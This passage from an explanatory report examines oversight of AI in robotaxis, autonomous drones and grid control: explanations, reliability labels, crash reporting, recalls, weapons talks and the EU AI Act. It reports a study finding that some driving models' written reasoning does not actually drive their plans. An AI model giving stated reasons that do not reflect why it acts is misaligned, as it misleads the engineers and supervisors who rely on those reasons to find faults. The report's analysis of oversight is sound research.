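Engineers and investigators have the time, but they need an explanation that reflects what the network did. Saliency maps, the heat maps that Rudin criticised, do not always provide one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them by replacing what trained image networks had learned with random numbers. This should completely change a map that reflects what a network has learned, but the maps from some popular methods barely changed.

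Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network does. A person who saw a pedestrian outlined would naturally think the network had recognised one. Other methods passed the test, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network's training. Rudin's objection that a map doesn't give the reason for the network's decision still applies.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they plan a path. A supervisor might read that the car is slowing because a cyclist is about to turn. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether such text guides the plan. Removing information about the car's own motion and its route made the models plan much worse, but removing the written reasoning hardly changed the plans.

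In those models, the text described the driving more than it caused it. The sentence about the cyclist could be true of the scene and still have nothing to do with why the car slowed. If the car later failed to slow for a cyclist, engineers who had relied on the text would look for the fault in the wrong place. Developers can reward a model for writing reasons that match its path. Nvidia did this with its driving model Alpamayo-R1 and reported that the reasons and the path then agreed more often. Such agreement makes the text more useful for predicting what the car will do next, but it doesn't prove that the car acts for the stated reason.

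A supervisor can test a model's written reason the way engineers test a detector's score. If the reason given for slowing is a cyclist, the supervisor can remove the cyclist from the recorded scene and run it again. If the car still slows, the reason was wrong or incomplete. This test takes time and a simulator, so it is practical in a laboratory but not while driving.

### Telling people how reliable the advice is

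Telling people how well a system has been tested may help more than giving them its reasons. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, and only 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Trained people can apparently use a statement about reliability that others ignore.

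It did not necessarily make the cadets more accurate, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the label. In real use, the value of such a label depends on the testing behind it. If an army called a drone's software "extensively tested" after trials in the desert, well-trained officers could trust it too much in snow. A more useful label would state the test conditions, so that officers could see when they no longer applied.

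### Advice in grid control rooms

Power grids suit this kind of supervision best, because operators can often prepare for a failure before it happens. NERC advised in 2024 that operators should keep the final decision when they use AI. That is realistic when they are choosing in the afternoon how to protect the grid against losing a line that evening. Having the final decision would have helped operators little in Spain once the plants had begun to disconnect.

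Some developers design their tools so that the operator has to make a real final decision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool shows several possible actions with evidence for and against each, so an operator has to compare them and can't just click "accept". The same paper describes a proposed assistant that would raise an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions, giving the operator time to understand the problem. Both ideas fit what Romeo and Conti found about critical thinking, but the paper reports no trial showing that operators catch more errors with them.

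*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to run such a trial. Participants respond to simulated threats to a grid with advice from a neural network. The researchers record how long each solution takes, how many changes it makes to the grid and how far any equipment remains outside its limits. They also measure trust with a questionnaire and mental effort partly from the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall when people work harder. Mental effort matters because checking advice adds to operators' work. Bainbridge described an earlier study in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

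Their pilot had one participant, so it could show which parts of the tool were awkward to use but not how reliably operators reject bad advice. A utility could measure this by planting wrong recommendations in simulator exercises and counting how many its operators catch. If they caught 29 in a row, the utility could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten under those conditions. They might still miss more on an ordinary night shift, because people watch for mistakes when they know they are in an exercise.

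## Who can learn what happened and order a stop

When supervisors miss a machine's mistake, someone else has to find out about it and keep it from happening again. In the United States, federal officials get a report within days of a serious robotaxi crash, and a state can take the cars off the road. Nobody outside an army has comparable powers when one of its drones hits the wrong building. American utility regulators have only begun to ask where utilities use AI.

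| | Self-driving cars (US) | Armed drones | Power grids (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report a failure? | Companies that a federal order names, if there was a crash | Military units, to their own superiors | Utilities, if the disturbance was large, whatever caused it |
| Who can get the data? | Federal and state agencies; the public sees an edited version | The army that launched the drone, and whoever finds the wreckage | NERC and federal regulators, if anyone recorded it |
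| Who can order a halt? | The company, the federal regulator through a recall, or a state through its permits | Commanders and their government | Grid operators, for a single plant or line |
| Who is liable? | Usually the company, under ordinary injury law | The state, in principle; rarely the manufacturer | Unsettled for AI |

### What robotaxi companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal crash-reporting rules. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. It must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Only the five-day rule covers driver-assistance features such as Tesla's, and for them a tow-away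 alone doesn't require a report.

Several details make the order hard to evade. It covers any crash in which the software was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the software hand over control just before impact. Even an unverified complaint or news story is enough to trigger the reporting deadline. A company must also report a crash in which its car touched nothing if someone alleges that the car's driving contributed. That would include the case of the pickup that fell from a road near the Golden Gate Bridge after a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, 50 reports that were each 100 days late would reach the cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

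But the order requires a report only when there is a physical impact. Waymo says none of its 11 entries into closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026 caused a collision, so the order did not require it to report any of them. Most were apparently not public before Waymo's recall. When California's DMV announced its freeway ban, it described three cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame and a fourth that tried to get around a highway patrol car, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The fourth car was trying to pass a police traffic break and did not enter a closed lane, so regulators had publicly described only three of the 11. The recall documents that Rivers summarised added the other eight, which took place between October 1 and November 6. Passengers may have posted videos of some of those, and the department may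 have known of more than it listed.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. It also declined to collect total mileage because it uses the reports it does collect as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies' safety records.

NHTSA has a point that reporting every near miss would take a lot of work, since a car that brakes for a cyclist could count as one and a large fleet would produce many. Reporting only a short list of serious violations, which could include entering a closed lane, passing a stopped school bus and ignoring a police officer, would take much less. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, a rate of about 100 a year. At the two hours NHTSA allows for a crash report, reporting these would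 take Waymo about 200 hours a year, or about 1% of the 19,208 hours the agency expects all companies to spend on reporting.

### What companies may keep confidential

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report from the public: the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders need these parts most. Without the first two, they cannot tell whether crashes began after an update or whether the operating domain, the main limit on driverless cars, was working.

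Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to withhold every written account of its crashes. It released all 17 after most of a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, which found that Tesla's software was not to blame for most of the crashes. If so, the secrecy mainly hid information that favored Tesla. Tesla still blacks out most of its reports on driver-assistance crashes, so Electrek is matching them one by one to news stories about fatal accidents (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*).

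Late or false reports can keep facts from NHTSA, but confidentiality does not, because the agency receives the full reports and can demand more. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found many reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, and it opened an audit. In its first report of one crash, Cruise did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA has refused to require independent verification of reports, arguing that it would delay them and that the agency also checks police records, complaints and the news.

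NHTSA cannot pass confidential material to state governments either. California has partly solved this problem by requiring companies to send it crash reports directly, in the federal format. Companies will have to keep sending these reports even if the federal government drops its own requirement, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

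### Permits and recalls

Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Pony.ai's case involved conventional software. In 2021, a rounding error caused a diagnostic check to indicate falsely that a test car was in the wrong place. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code, which engineers could read, and NHTSA accepted the remedy.

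When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the California DMV thought revoking the company's permit was too drastic and had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The department can now order such a reduction. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The freeway ban of November 2026 was one such restriction, and it let Waymo continue on city streets.

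The new rules also require companies to test for 50,000 miles at each stage before they can carry paying passengers in cars without a driver. That is enough to reveal very poor driving, but too little to measure safety. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. Cars five times as dangerous would average 0.94 and would still have a 39% chance of finishing without one. The more demanding requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

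California's police can now send a company a notice when one of its self-driving cars breaks a traffic law. These notices began on July 1, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, and the company has 72 hours to respond, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The department can then ask for video and for plots of the car's speed, braking, steering and distance from whatever it might have hit. It could use these to judge whether the car behaved acceptably, even if nobody could explain the network's decisions.

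Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it stays there, and whether it blocks an emergency vehicle. But the rule covers only cars that a person has to retrieve or drive. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the city's transportation authority counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, while Waymo knew of 62 that someone had to retrieve. If the rest drove on by themselves, the rule would have covered about 4% of the stalls.

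A software recall is weaker than it sounds. It requires a company to tell NHTSA and the public about a safety defect, even one it has already fixed. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a May 2025 recall for software that Waymo had finished replacing the previous December. The notice still gave the public a record of the fault. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses, but companies usually file recalls themselves and write the account of the cause.

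A recall also doesn't necessarily stop the cars. When Waymo filed its closed-lane recall on November 19, it had no permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The state ban and Waymo's own suspension of freeway trips elsewhere had already removed the danger. NHTSA says it wants federal rules to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state ones. A single standard would spare companies from preparing the same report in several formats, but if Congress also removed the states' permit powers, federal officials would need an equally quick way to restrict a fleet.

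### New rules in Europe and at the UN

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The vehicle must drive as safely as a careful and competent human. The government can suspend an authorisation, and a company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board does similar work in the United States, but it can only recommend changes.

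The European Union has approved types of fully automated vehicle under a common regulation since 2022. Manufacturers must show regulators how they manage safety and must report serious problems once the vehicles are in use. A draft UN regulation, which a working party approved in January 2026, similarly requires a safety case, an audit of the company and monitoring on the road. These rules require evidence about the whole system and continuing access to its record, but they don't require a company to explain each decision of a neural network.

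### Weapons: the army investigates itself

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes. The weapon must keep its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator.

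A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has asked for regular reports on which weapons the Pentagon approves. But the reviewers, testers and users all answer to the same department, and the directive gives no outsider a right to see the logs after a strike.

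Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they adopt. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. States don't have to publish these reviews, and few do, so a reader of an accident report usually can't tell whether the reviewers foresaw the failure.

### The talks in Geneva

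Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On September 5, 2026, the treaty's 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons. TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia had obtained late changes, including to the section on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the changes had "substantially diluted" three years of work.

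On November 21 the governments agreed to start drafting international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. The members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a treaty.

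Supporters of a binding treaty, such as Austria, argue that existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon, so each army can decide for itself. A non-binding text leaves an army free to change its decision during a war. Supporters also fear that cheap autonomous drones will spread to armed groups, and they want a clear rule before many countries depend on such weapons.

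The United States and Russia say the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. American officials add that better weapon guidance may spare civilians, so an early ban could do harm. Opponents of a treaty also doubt that anyone could enforce it, because the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army could change after an inspection without the inspector knowing.

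This is a good argument against relying on a treaty alone, but not against having one. Laws against attacking civilians are also hard to enforce, yet they shape training and allow prosecutions. But countries may leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. Experts drafting the new rules could make them easier to enforce by requiring armies to record each launch, including the software version and the limits the commander set. Those records would help only if somebody outside the army could see them, and the convention has no inspectors of its own.

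### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to restrict what an army does with its software. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that a company should be free to refuse to sell them for that use. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose and argued that the law and the government, not a contractor, should set the limits on military operations. It also regarded Anthropic's ability to change its models as a security risk, because a supplier with that ability might interfere with a mission.

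American courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic could lawfully be designated a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted the security argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

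Both sides have a reasonable concern about who can stop a machine. A developer may know of failures that its customer has not seen, and Waymo can withdraw its own cars when it finds a failure. An army can't depend on a weapon that a company might switch off during a battle. The developer could disclose its test results and warn of known failures, while only the army could disable the software. That would not settle Anthropic's objection, which was also about whether some uses were acceptable at all.

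### Grid rules that predate learned controllers

American utilities must follow standards that NERC writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces. They must report large disturbances, and a grid operator can order a power station to change its output or disconnect. These rules apply whether a person, a relay or a neural network caused the trouble. But most of the standards date from before anyone proposed learned controllers for the grid, so they include no tests for them.

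One unresolved legal question in Mondaq (2026) is whether regulators would treat a violation caused by an AI system like one caused by a person. Another is how a company can meet NERC's requirements for controlling changes to important computers if its supplier keeps updating the model. Companies that use similar AI to bid in electricity markets might also unintentionally push up prices together, and could then be accused of manipulation.

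Mondaq found that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. New York's followed on September 17, giving electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted standards for managing AI.

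The commission can't investigate or halt software it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory, even though listing a controller doesn't make it safer. The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set. That could include both a customer-service chatbot and a controller that switches transformers. To be useful in an emergency, the list would have to show which systems can operate equipment without a person's approval, and how to turn them off.

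The power industry is writing its own tests for AI. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, has launched a project called SAFERai.power, and more than 25 organisations have joined, including NERC, the grid operator PJM, Microsoft and Nvidia. T&D World reports that the project will produce a catalogue of risks and failure modes, templates for suppliers and utilities to document their evidence, and an open-source assessment tool. It will also sort systems by how much autonomy they have, so that a forecasting tool faces fewer checks than a controller. Common templates would let regulators compare products. But the project is voluntary, some of its members sell AI, and it has no power to order anyone to disconnect a product that fails.

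### What the EU AI Act requires

Europe's general law on AI treats software as *high-risk* if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the systems, make them record events automatically and design them so that people can oversee them. A company that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if the system presents a serious risk. Authorities can demand documents, and in some cases source code, and can take a dangerous system off the market.

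It isn't clear that these duties would cover every learned grid controller. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A program that shut down an overheating transformer would fit this description better than one that set voltages all day, though the voltage controller could do more damage. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk AI makes about them, but it exempts critical infrastructure. For power grids, European lawmakers relied instead on logs, oversight and the power to withdraw a system.

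The Act's main duties have not begun. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Road vehicles mostly stay under their own approval rules.

The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security. Governments wanted to keep control of their own defence, and a product safety law would suit weapons poorly. As a result, the Act will eventually require a European utility to keep records of a controller that protects a transformer, but it does not require an army to keep records of a drone that selects its own targets.

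### Who pays

Someone hurt by a robotaxi in the United States can sue under ordinary state law. The company often owns the car, operates it and wrote the software, so it can't easily blame anyone else. Claims are harder when a driver supervises the system, because the company can say the driver should have stepped in. In Britain the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

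If AI damages the grid, Mondaq suggests that a court might blame the supplier for a defective algorithm or the power company for poor testing and supervision. The court might also hold the power company liable even if it was not at fault, if the court considered the activity abnormally dangerous. Insurance policies may exclude losses from AI, so a company could gain the right to sue a small supplier but still recover little.

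Victims of war have the least legal recourse. International law requires a state to make reparation for unlawful attacks, but a civilian in Zaporizhzhia has no practical way to collect from Russia. American law largely protects the military from claims over combat, and often protects contractors that built what the government specified.

An EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that one is likely, the court can presume the defect, and the company then has to disprove it. This gives the company a reason to keep good records even if it can't explain its neural network.

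### Whether logs and a power to stop can replace an explanation

Regulators can often halt a machine without understanding it. California's officials didn't have to know whether Waymo's cars had missed the cones or had seen them and driven through anyway, because a car kept on city streets can't enter a closed freeway lane. Records can also matter more than being able to read a machine's logic, as investigators in Spain found when simple devices had left no records.

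Deciding when to let the machine start again is harder than deciding to stop it. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, counts the June closed-lane recall as the third time one of Waymo's quick remedies failed. An engineer who could read the faulty rule could check that a correction covered it. If no one can read the rule, a regulator has to rely on tests, and a halt cuts off new evidence.

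Before the ban, Waymo's fleet entered a closed lane about once every 3.6 days. Suppose its test cars, with specialists at the wheel, now make 2% as many freeway trips. With the old software, they would try to enter a closed lane about once every six months. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 18 months without an attempt to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software was any better. If it sought out roadworks and met 50 times as many per trip, it could show this in about 11 days. But the result would apply only to closures like the ones it had chosen, and someone would still have to judge which others might confuse the cars.

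Better logs would help with that judgement. A record of speed and steering shows what a car did. If the company also keeps the sensor data and the exact version of the software, engineers can rerun the scene with the cones moved or the truck removed. This gives them part of what an explanation would, at least for similar scenes. Regulators could require companies to keep these files after any serious violation and to rerun the scene for an investigator. A company that replaced its software every few weeks and kept no old versions could not do this.

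The power to order a stop also works best when small failures come before large ones. Waymo's 11 entries served as a warning and injured nobody. A learned grid controller might give no such warning if its flaw appeared only during a rare combination of outages, when it could black out a region before anyone switched it off. A utility could limit the damage by using the controller at a few substations first and testing what happens when staff disconnect it.

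For autonomous weapons, logs and stop orders are a poor substitute for foresight. The army that launched a drone holds the records, decides whether a strike was a mistake and orders the next launch. Even an honest army may lose the log when the drone explodes, and it can't recall a drone that has no antenna. The safety of people in the target area therefore depends almost entirely on what the commander knew and what limits the commander set before the launch.
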